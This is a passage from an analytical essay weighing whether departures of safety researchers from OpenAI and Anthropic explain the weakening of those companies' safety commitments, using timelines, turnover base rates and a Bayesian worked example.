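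A wave of departures like this would be expected if staff were reacting to decisions the company had already taken, and the closure was a new decision for them to react to. But Kokotajlo's phrase is his guess about other people's motives. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. In Goldman's account, the spokesperson did not dispute his numbers or offer other reasons for the departures.

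Without individual explanations for the departures, Salib looked to the researchers' interests. He described OpenAI as arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk, with the best models to study and a good position for raising the alarm. People who believed in the danger, he reasoned, would give that up only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. He rejected the possibility that the team had become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable.

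The argument has some force in Leike's case. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* reports that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it was the best place to do this research. But Salib goes too far in treating an abandoned commitment as the only possible reason to leave. Leike soon joined Anthropic, where he could continue in the same field with access to advanced models, and Sutskever raised billions of dollars for his own laboratory. People with such good alternatives could leave over a moderate disagreement. Their departures are evidence that they expected to do better work elsewhere, but not necessarily that OpenAI had given up on safety.

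### The founders of Anthropic

An earlier group left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and founded a competitor, Anthropic. The group included Dario Amodei, who had been vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, who had been vice president of safety and policy. Fortune (2025), citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that the pair described Altman's tactics towards the people around him as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

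If that is why they left, they were protesting against something that had already happened. But the complaint is about how a chief executive treated people, not about a safety commitment that OpenAI had broken. Neither company had a safety framework at the time, so there was no detailed public text to check a complaint against. The Amodeis have also run a direct rival ever since, which is a reason to be careful with their criticisms of Altman. Their exit is therefore a precedent for leaving OpenAI over its leadership, but it is little evidence that broken commitments cause people to leave.

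### Lost trust and lost influence

The same doubt applies to the 2024 departures. Perhaps people left because they no longer trusted the leadership or could no longer influence it, and would have left regardless of what happened to any particular commitment.

Testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ended in a jury verdict for the company in 2026, supports this. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said there was "no one single cause" (Click2Houston, 2026). She described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed he had written a memo to the board alleging a "consistent pattern of lying".

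The memo ran to 52 pages, and The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the work behind it took Sutskever a year. Since that year ended by November 2023, he must have started months before OpenAI promised the 20%. The broken promise therefore can't have caused his initial distrust, although it may have made it worse.

In Leike's case, lost influence is hard to separate from the failing commitment. Every time an executive turned down a request, the team got less of what OpenAI had promised and saw again how little say it had. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, summarised Leike's complaint as too few resources for Superalignment and too little say over the company's work. Neither Kahn nor Goldman and Kahn quote a passage from Leike's thread that mentions the 20% figure. He may have cared about the computing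 power and hardly at all about whether OpenAI had publicly promised it.

Among his reasons for leaving, Kokotajlo singled out the removal of the directors, which was a loss of oversight. He told Goldman that the plan in 2022 had been to obtain voluntary commitments from AI companies and use them as a template for laws. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of advanced AI models, he called it "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. But he said this in August 2024, four months after he had quit.

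If OpenAI had given the Superalignment team everything it asked for, Leike might well have stayed longer, though he also disagreed with the leadership about its wider priorities. Kokotajlo would probably have left anyway, since he was already thinking about it before the board lost its safety-focused members. More computing power would not have repaired Sutskever's relationship with Altman. If protest means leaving over a particular broken commitment, Leike's departure is a good example and the other two are doubtful.

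The protest account could be broadened to include people who leave because they no longer believe the company will keep its commitments in general. Kokotajlo would then fit well, but the account would be harder to test, because someone who loses faith in this way may leave before any written promise has changed. Kokotajlo quit a year before OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. An outsider looking only at those two dates might conclude that the framework weakened because people like him had gone, when he may have seen early where the company was heading.

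Someone can also distrust a leader without defending a particular safety commitment. Fortune reports that Murati told staff in 2023 that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Yet according to Kahn's sources, she was among the executives who turned down the Superalignment team's requests for computing power.

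## The view that commercial pressure causes both

Commercial pressure could lead safety staff to leave a company and the company to weaken its commitments in the same period, so the two would appear together even if neither affected the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends half its quarters under heavy pressure. In each of those quarters there is a 40% chance that a senior safety researcher leaves and, independently, a 30% chance that a commitment weakens. In the calmer quarters the chances are 10% and 5%. Over a long period, commitments would weaken in 25% of the quarters with a departure and 15% of the quarters without one, and an outsider who couldn't see the pressure might easily conclude that the departures caused the difference.

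This view holds only if commercial pressure affects staff departures and safety commitments separately. If the pressure weakens the commitments only by driving staff out, the departures are also a cause.

### Four kinds of pressure

When a competitor releases a stronger model, managers may cut testing time to catch up, and the people who run the tests may tire of this and leave. Executives may separately decide that a promise to stop is pointless while others carry on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME this reason when the company dropped its pause pledge. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Futurism, he also told the magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. Semafor reports that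 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators getting involved.

Fundraising could weaken commitments and drive staff away for different reasons. Investors may see a promise to stop training as a risk to their money, while staff may object to who the investors are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* linked Mrinank Sharma's resignation to Anthropic's need to raise billions, and listed taking money from authoritarian regimes among the company's compromises. The outlet made that link itself, since the passage it quotes from Sharma mentions only "pressures". A share sale can also make employees rich enough to leave, whatever they think of the company's policies.

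Revenue affects policy because customers who dislike a safeguard can buy from someone else. It also affects safety staff through budgets, because chips and engineers used to serve paying customers aren't available for safety research.

Government pressure is only partly commercial. A defence ministry can threaten a company's contracts to make it relax its terms, and researchers may resign over military work whether or not the company gives in. A government that declines to regulate AI also removes the prospect that rivals will soon face the same limits. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon's ultimatum of February 2026 came about a year after work on the new Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had begun, so it can't have started the rewrite, though it might have affected the final stages.

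### What changed in version 3 of the RSP

Williams and Freund compared Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with its replacement and found that the company had weakened its promises about future models but kept the protections it already had.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose risks Anthropic can't keep acceptable | No training or deployment | No promise to stop, but a public report must explain the decision to go ahead |
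| Existing ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological risks | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft of a model by state-level hackers | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that could automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A similar case, recommended for the whole industry |
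| Nuclear and radiological threats | Covered | Not covered |
| Competitors with more effective safeguards | No general promise to match them | A significant effort to match them at comparable cost |

Anthropic's exception for competitors used to be in a footnote, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a whole appendix for commitments related to competitors. Williams and Freund point out that the default has also changed. It used to be strict future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if others didn't follow. Now the default is Anthropic's current safeguards, and it will add the stricter ones only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

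In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals aren't binding, but the company says missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic mostly evaluates itself in both documents. An outside review is required only if a model could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

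### A year of drafting

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3. In 2023 he had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He was not at Anthropic when it made its original promises, but he began advising it on its policy about a year later and joined full-time in January 2025, working mainly on the RSP. He says he started pushing for the new version the following month, and he takes significant responsibility for it.

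Karnofsky's role partly fits the idea that newcomers feel less bound by promises they didn't make. But he had helped to invent the type of policy he was revising, and he says he never meant it to make one careful company slow down while others went ahead. METR's 2023 description of such policies allowed a developer to continue in some scenarios if its rivals' risks were unacceptably high, but the developer would have had to tell its staff, board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe.

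While Karnofsky was arguing for a replacement, Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy, on 31 March and 14 May 2025. He describes the process as long and laborious, and rejects the idea that the company could change its policy whenever it liked. People outside the leadership knew about the proposal. Some saw previews and sent him questions, and colleagues discussed whether the new Roadmap would push the company as hard as the old commitments had.

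The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose any change before it went to the board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he had confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently", presumably shortly before publication. The decision therefore has a range of dates, since the proposal existed from February 2025, the company settled on an overhaul some months before publication, and formal approval came last.

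Sharma resigned about a year into this process, so his departure can't have started it. To attribute version 3 to the loss of advocates, someone would have to name a person who left earlier, or show that the board was still undecided in February 2026 and that Sharma's objection would have affected its decision. But an employee who saw a draft could have left in protest at any time during that year.

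### The reasons for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons for the revision. The first was that its tests could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study is finished, more powerful models are available.

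The second reason was that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said that achieving it would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

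Karnofsky said Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build the required defences in that time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought a pause would not have been worth it, because several competitors would have treated it as an opportunity and the public would have seen it as a false alarm.

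He also said the old rules were distorting the company's judgement. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged Anthropic, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. His account of the pressure is more convincing than most of what the company said about the change, because it reflects badly on an employer he was defending.

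Karnofsky says the main reason for the revision was to correct design flaws, and that neither a new danger nor a recent disappointment over regulation prompted it. He would not call it a surrender to commercial pressure. An AI company with no competitors would also be uncertain about biological risks, but it could wait for the trial results, which Anthropic believed it could not do. Karnofsky also says he wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", so by his own account commercial costs influenced what he thought a good policy was.

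The pressure Karnofsky describes would also affect staff directly, since the employees who assess dangerous capabilities have to make the uncomfortable finding. Some of them might leave over it, but his account doesn't mention anyone who did. Karnofsky himself stayed and tried to remove the source of the pressure.

### Broken trust and unchanged safeguards

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had broken promises that others had relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He was glad the company had admitted it in advance instead of quietly ignoring its rule later, but he thought it should still face the consequences. He also didn't accept that the old exception covered the change. That exception had let Anthropic follow a reckless competitor across a dangerous threshold, when its own models would add little risk, but he argued that the new policy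 allowed Anthropic to cross first.

Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, particularly the loss of the pledge, but became more positive after studying it. They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would not have the same effect. Losing the pledge worried them less than it worried other people, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because the pledge had always had an exception. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

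They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, as Anthropic reasons, the company should campaign for regulation harder than it seems to be doing. This makes the political climate a weaker excuse.

If Williams and Freund were right to doubt the pledge, Anthropic may have become unwilling to pause alone before it admitted this in February 2026. The pressure that changed its mind would then have come earlier too, perhaps as far back as October 2024, when the company widened the exception for competitors.

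Mowshowitz's criticism also somewhat complicates the common-cause account. He says that some Anthropic employees had described the policy to outsiders as a strong commitment. If they believed this, or joined the company because of it, then dropping the pledge could itself lead them to leave. Competition might still be the original cause, but the weakened commitment would also be a cause of the departures.

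### Staying ahead for safety's sake

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left around the end of August 2026, thinks the staff's idealism is part of the explanation. He worked on training models to use computers and later led a team that built internal tools for researchers, but was not on the safety staff.

According to Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Anthropic's premise was that the world would be better off if the people who built powerful AI understood its dangers and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He thinks Anthropic's leaders and staff sincerely believe this. But if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and safety compromises that keep it ahead become easier to justify. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall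 behind.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. The belief that it should race its competitors also gave the company a reason to think badly of them, because the case for racing was weaker if they seemed trustworthy. Zarkesh now considers his own earlier view of OpenAI's Sam Altman "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

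A conviction like this could cause both the departures and the weakened commitments without anyone being greedy. It affects policy by making a unilateral pause look irresponsible. Anthropic argued similarly for version 3, saying, as quoted by Williams and Freund, that if it fell behind it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". The conviction affects staff because those who stop believing it lose their main reason for working there. Zarkesh says he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

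There are some reasons to be careful with Zarkesh's letter. He wrote it after about three months and hundreds of conversations outside the company, which he says strengthened his doubts, so it doesn't record exactly what he thought when he resigned. He also stayed for six months after Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. He gives the company a great deal of credit for costly decisions, including its delay of a major training run. Those decisions show that staying ahead did not always take priority.

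### The reversal on data retention

Zarkesh cites the pause pledge and the "reversal of the decision to drop ZDR" as examples of safety policies that gave way to competition. ZDR stands for zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI company discards a business customer's prompts and the model's answers once it has processed them. Zarkesh regards dropping ZDR as a safety measure and is complaining that Anthropic brought it back.

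On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class, and began keeping the data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it was "not sufficient". Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes the company's warning that the change posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

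Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and that Palantir demanded an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a monitoring system compatible with zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' rules that day. Anthropic dropped the requirement about two weeks later.

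Press accounts of the change differ because they describe two stages of it. According to the headline of Willing's article, Anthropic dropped the retention requirement, while Metz reports in November that the requirement still stands. In September, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models until a new system was ready. An early version of that system arrived on 23 November. Customers who use it must still keep the data for 30 days, but can do so in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of attack and alerts both Anthropic and the customer, but only the customer can read what triggered the alert.

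Zarkesh is therefore right about the first stage, because Anthropic suspended a safeguard for some customers after calling it necessary. The second stage is less clearly a weakening. The new system should catch an outsider who has stolen a customer's password about as well as the June rule did. It would do less against a customer who is the culprit, because that customer decides what to do about the alert.

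This episode is the common-cause account's clearest evidence that commercial pressure changes policy. Anthropic predicted the commercial cost in writing, named customers imposed it, a rival made it easier for customers to leave, and Anthropic reversed its policy. Nobody has linked the reversal to the loss of a particular safety advocate. OpenAI's offer may have affected the timing more than the substance, since Anthropic had designed its new system with more than 100 customers and probably started before 19 August. But the episode doesn't show whether commercial pressure also causes resignations. Zarkesh left at about the same time, but he doesn't say that data retention was the reason.

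### Why then?

Anthropic had competitors, investors and customers the whole time its pause pledge was in force. If commercial pressure explains why the company dropped the pledge in February 2026, it also has to explain why the company kept the pledge in 2024 and reissued the policy in May 2025.

The best answer is that the pressure was fairly steady while the promise became harder to keep. In 2023, the hardest requirements applied to models that didn't exist, so Anthropic gave up almost nothing by promising to meet them. By February 2026, its leadership thought its models might well reach those thresholds within two years. This would also explain why Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, which it had already built at what it called reasonable cost, and gave up the requirements that might have forced it to stop. The drawbacks of the new data retention rule became clear within weeks, and the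 policy lasted less than three months.

Commercial pressure explains the departures less well. If keeping a promise will soon cost a company money, the staff who write and apply it come under pressure, so resignations should be concentrated among those who assess capabilities and safeguards. Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, loosely fits this pattern, but Zarkesh worked on something else, and one resignation is very little evidence.

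The arrival of one determined person could matter as much as any departure, and would explain the timing more simply. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, began arguing for a new policy in February and got one a year later. The pledge might have lasted longer if Anthropic had hired someone who supported it. Competition may have influenced the decision to hire him, or the company may just have wanted an expert on the subject.

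Commercial pressure is also easy to find in hindsight, whether or not it caused a policy change, because AI companies release models and raise money so often that some commercial event will fall close to any such change. Policy changes are frequent too. Anthropic lists three more versions of the RSP between the start of April and the end of May 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. From late February until then, no day was more than about three weeks from a new version. A fair test would require choosing measures of pressure in advance, such as the revenue that a safeguard puts at risk or how close a model is to a threshold, and then checking whether both resignations and weakened commitments follow increases in those measures.

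The account would be wrong if departures still predicted weakened commitments after controlling for commercial pressure. In the invented example, a commitment has a 30% chance of weakening in a high-pressure quarter whether or not anybody leaves. But if companies repeatedly faced equal pressure over two equally expensive commitments, and weakened the one whose main defender had left but kept the one whose defender had stayed, pressure alone could not explain the difference. For version 3 of the RSP, the strongest evidence against the account would be board papers showing that the directors rejected an early draft because a particular employee objected, then approved much the same draft after that employee left.

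## What each view predicts, and what timing can show

Board papers of that kind are not public, so outsiders have to compare the accounts, including coincidence, by what they would expect to see if each were true.

| | Loss of advocates | Protest | Common cause | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Exit, then decision, then publication | Decision or breach, then exit; publication may come before or after the exit | Pressure first, then exits and weakening in either order | Any order |
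| Who leaves | People with influence over the commitment | People who knew of the decision and objected | People most exposed to the pressure, including some outside safety | Anyone, at the usual rate |
| What they say | Anything, including purely personal reasons | They name the decision, ideally matching an earlier objection | They complain of pace, resources or rivals, or take a better offer | Mostly reasons unrelated to the commitment |
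| Developers with stable safety staff | Weaken less often | Have mostly kept their commitments, or their staff would have left | Weaken about as often under equal pressure | Weaken about as often |
| Advocates are replaced | Weakening slows if the successors have equal standing and conviction | No effect on the commitment; successors may leave over the next breach | No effect while the pressure lasts | No effect |

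The order of events helps distinguish the loss-of-advocates account from the protest account. It is less useful for ruling out the common-cause account, because pressure might affect either the policy or the staff first.

People's reasons for leaving matter a great deal on the protest account, but hardly at all if commitments weaken because they lose an advocate. If the head of a testing team moves abroad for her husband's job, the commitment to testing still loses a defender. An exit unrelated to policy is therefore a better test of whether individuals matter than a resignation on principle. Studies of other organisations have used sudden deaths for this reason.

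Replacing a departed safety advocate is also a good test in theory, because pressure alone can't easily explain why a commitment would recover under a successor who cares as much about safety. But management chooses the successor, and executives who want a looser policy may choose someone who agrees with them. So a commitment that keeps weakening after the company fills the post doesn't refute the loss-of-advocates account.

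"Stable safety staff" is also hard to define because these companies are growing so fast. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the British firm Zeki Data estimates Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year. At that rate, a company with ten safety specialists in a staff of 100 would have a staff of 252 a year later. If it hired no more safety specialists, their share would fall from 10% to 4% without any departures. If the commitment then weakened, an outsider might count that as evidence against the loss-of-advocates account, even though the advocates had lost much of their influence.

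Nothing in the table clearly separates common cause from coincidence. That takes a separate measure of commercial pressure.

### Decision dates and publication dates

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took about a year to reach publication, so its publication date is a poor guide to when the company decided on it. A commitment can also lose force before anyone formally decides to change it. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that when Anthropic tried to prepare the safeguards for ASL-4, the urgency it had brought to ASL-3 "was no longer present". The company seemed to have to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual security improvements made in the hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky doesn't say when this happened, and he was arguing that the old policy worked badly. But if he is right, staff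 could have seen the commitment weakening while its text was still in force.

An invented timeline shows how a resignation can come before an announcement and still follow the decision. Suppose that a company has promised outside audits of its models:

- **12 January:** Executives circulate a draft policy without the audits.
- **20 January:** The head of testing objects in writing.
- **3 February:** The executives settle on the draft.
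- **10 February:** She gives notice.
- **2 March:** She announces her resignation.
- **18 March:** The board approves the policy.
- **6 April:** The company publishes it.

The advocate gave notice a week after the executives decided to drop the promise. Outsiders see only her departure on 2 March and the dropped promise on 6 April, so to them the company seems to have lost an advocate and then dropped the promise five weeks later.

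Even the full timeline leaves some doubt. If the directors were still undecided in March, her absence might also have affected their vote. If she had instead given notice on 25 January because she expected to lose the argument, she would have left before the decision but still because of it. Such anticipation makes a protest look like a loss of advocates.

Staff can also leave some time after the event that made them want to go. Realtid's Swedish report *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival* covers exits from Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. It notes that several coincided with early employees passing the one-year mark in their share programmes. A researcher who decides to quit over a broken promise may wait months for her shares, and by then the company may have changed something else.

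The publication date itself may be wrong. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. In nine cases, a developer had changed a file's text without changing its version label. Two of these changes were material, meaning that they altered something like a commitment's scope, its threshold or who must act. Anyone dating commitments by version label would miss these changes or put them in the wrong month.

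Zhu also compared twelve pairs of successive versions, one commitment at a time. For eight pairs, the developer had published an explanation of the revision but no marked-up text. These explanations omitted 30% of the material changes, and for another 34% they gave only the kind of commitment affected or left out the direction of the change. Together, these two groups included 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. A chronology built from company announcements will therefore tend to omit weakened commitments, including some that staff may have known about and left because of.

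These percentages are less certain than they look. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, Zhu settled disputed cases, and no other person coded the texts independently. When two further Claude models recoded a sample, their labels largely matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had weakened, but much less on whether the company had announced the change.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company's internal processes and its public text can change separately. Staff may therefore leave over a change that never appears in the text, or be untroubled by one that alarms outsiders.

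It is therefore safer to give a decision a range of dates, from the first serious draft to final approval. Someone who left before the range began can't have been protesting that draft, although they may have expected something like it. A departure after the range ended can't have caused the decision. If the departure falls inside the range, as Mrinank Sharma's apparently did, the order of events doesn't support either account by itself.

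### How often coincidence would produce the pattern

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists Murati's departure in September 2024 and Lilian Weng's in November among the exits from OpenAI, and asserts that they "are not separate unrelated incidents". That may be true, but two senior departures in three months are evidence of a connection only if they would have been unlikely without one. Judging that requires a base rate, which is how often safety staff would leave if departures had nothing to do with commitments.

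Suppose a company has eight senior safety staff, each with a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and they decide independently. The chance that all eight stay for a year is 0.8^8, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one leaves is about 83%. The chance that at least one leaves within six months is about 59%.

Suppose that the company weakens a commitment on a random date. There is a 59% chance that a senior departure occurred in the six months before it. Including the six months afterwards makes the window a year long and raises the chance to 83%. Even if every weakened commitment were certain to cause a departure within that window, finding one would favour the protest account over coincidence by only about 1.2 to 1.

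The 20% is an assumption. The nearest published figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analysed LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many new employees were still at a company two years later. The last three columns of this table convert those figures, assuming people leave at a constant rate.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly exit rate | At least one of eight leaves in a year | At least one of eight leaves in six months |
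|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 59% | 36% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 63% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 80% | 55% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 83% | 59% |

The assumed rate matches Meta's and is close to OpenAI's, but it is nearly double Anthropic's. A departure around the time a commitment is weakened is therefore somewhat more informative at Anthropic than at OpenAI, though it would still not be surprising.

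SignalFire's figures cover all kinds of employees, not safety staff specifically, and its Meta figure covers the whole company. The Anthropic figure describes people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was much smaller, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess. Exit rates can also be much higher at a young company. Realtid reports that 13 of the original 42 staff at Thinking Machines left in a little over a year. At that rate, a group of eight people would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one member over the same period.

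Zeki Data's more recent figures, which Nolan reports, cover researchers and engineers. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. A company that hires quickly can have a high ratio and still lose many people, so these ratios don't measure exit rates. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough estimate of those rates. If Anthropic grew by 152% that year, its departures came to about 7% of the staff it had at the start. If OpenAI grew by 97%, its departures came to about 21%. This gives the same ranking as SignalFire's data, but the growth figures are averages over several years. Zeki also leaves out managers, so it may miss some of the team leaders whose exits attract the most attention.

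The assumption that people leave independently is doubtful too. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one major departure can spur others. In the extreme case, where all eight either leave together or stay together, the chance of any departure in a year falls from 83% to 20%, while the chance of five or more rises from about 1% to 20%. If departures come in waves, years with no departures and years in which half a team leaves are both more common than the simple calculation predicts.

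By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to about 16 in 2024. If that took a year, and each person had an independent 18% chance of leaving, the probability of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 3,000, so ordinary turnover is a poor explanation. The departures were probably connected, but job offers from a rival could explain that as well as a broken promise could.

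Looking at several companies at once makes coincidences easier to find. In the week Sharma left Anthropic, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans and two co-founders left xAI within 24 hours, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). With three companies like the one in the example, the chance of at least one senior safety departure in six months is 93%. Weakened commitments are also easy to find. In nine of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced, most of the changes to existing commitments were weakenings, removals or moves to another document. Almost any revision that happens to fall near a resignation can therefore be cited as a weakened commitment linked to it.

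### A worked example of weighing the accounts

A departure near a weakened commitment is weak evidence on its own, so judging between the hypotheses depends mostly on the details. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows how much each detail should count. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

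The three accounts overlap, but the hypotheses must be mutually exclusive. Each hypothesis in the example is therefore that a different account is the main explanation for a particular pairing of a departure and a weakened commitment. All three start with equal probability.

Suppose we learn that the company made its decision before the employee left. If the loss of an advocate was the main cause of the decision, this order would be surprising but possible, because other advocates might have left earlier. A reasonable likelihood is therefore 0.2. If the employee left in protest, the decision would usually come first, although an employee might leave because they expect it, so the likelihood is 0.9. A common cause could produce either order, which suggests a likelihood of 0.5.

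The likelihoods add up to 1.6. Dividing each by this total gives 0.13 for loss of advocates, 0.56 for protest and 0.31 for common cause.

Suppose that rival companies weakened similar commitments but kept their safety staff. This is likely (probability 0.8) if all the companies were under the same pressure, and unlikely (0.2) if commitments weaken mainly because the staff who defended them have left. It is also fairly unlikely (0.3) if staff leave in protest at weakened commitments, since the rivals' staff should then have left too.

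| | Loss of advocates | Protest | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of a decision before the exit | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Updated probability | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Likelihood of weakening at rivals with stable staff | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Final probability | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The second piece of evidence moves common cause ahead of protest. But all six likelihoods are judgements, and the ranking depends on one of them, the 0.3 for protest. That figure assumes that safety staff elsewhere would also have quit over a weakened commitment, but they may have taken their employers' promises less seriously or had nowhere better to go. If the likelihood is 0.6 instead, the final probabilities are 0.04 for loss of advocates, 0.55 for protest and 0.41 for common cause. Protest ranks first at any value above about 0.44, and nobody can estimate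 this likelihood precisely enough to rule that out.

The low result for loss of advocates is less sensitive to the assumed likelihoods. Raising its first likelihood from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts its final probability only to 0.13. The result depends much more on whether the decision came first. If there is only a 70% chance that it did, the probabilities after the first step are about 0.26 for loss of advocates, 0.42 for protest and 0.33 for common cause. That doubt about the date doubles the probability of loss of advocates at that step.

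The example also leaves out coincidence. If coincidence starts with the same probability as the other three hypotheses, and has likelihoods of 0.5 for the order of events and 0.6 for weakening at rivals, its final probability is 0.30. Protest then falls to 0.27 and common cause to 0.40. Much of the apparent support for common cause came from leaving out coincidence, which also predicts weakening at companies with stable staff.

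The systematic evidence about rivals covers changes to their commitments but not their staffing. Six of the seven developers whose revisions Zhu traced had at least one revision with more weakenings than strengthenings, counting removals and relocations as weakenings. But Zhu did not study staffing, so the comparison can't show which of those developers had kept their safety staff. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the main driver is known. If both came from the same statement in which a company blamed competition, the calculation would count one claim twice.

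### When departures make the next weakening easier

The example covers only one departure and one weakened commitment. Over several years, the main cause could change. Staff might leave in protest after a company weakens one commitment, as the protest account predicts. With fewer people left to object, the company could then weaken another more easily, as the loss-of-advocates account predicts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposal to weaken a commitment has a 30% chance of passing when all eight advocates still work at the company. Each time a proposal passes, two advocates quit, and the next proposal's chance of passing rises by ten percentage points. After two weakened commitments, the chance is 50%. Steadily rising commercial pressure could produce the same increase even if the departures had no effect, so a run of weakened commitments and departures at one company can't establish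 feedback between the two.

Tracking what happens after the company replaces the advocates would help to tell the two explanations apart. Once people of similar standing fill the posts, the chance of a proposal passing should fall back towards 30% if the departures matter, but stay at 50% if only pressure matters. To check the other half of the loop, researchers would also need to test whether departures became more frequent after the company passed a proposal than after it rejected one.

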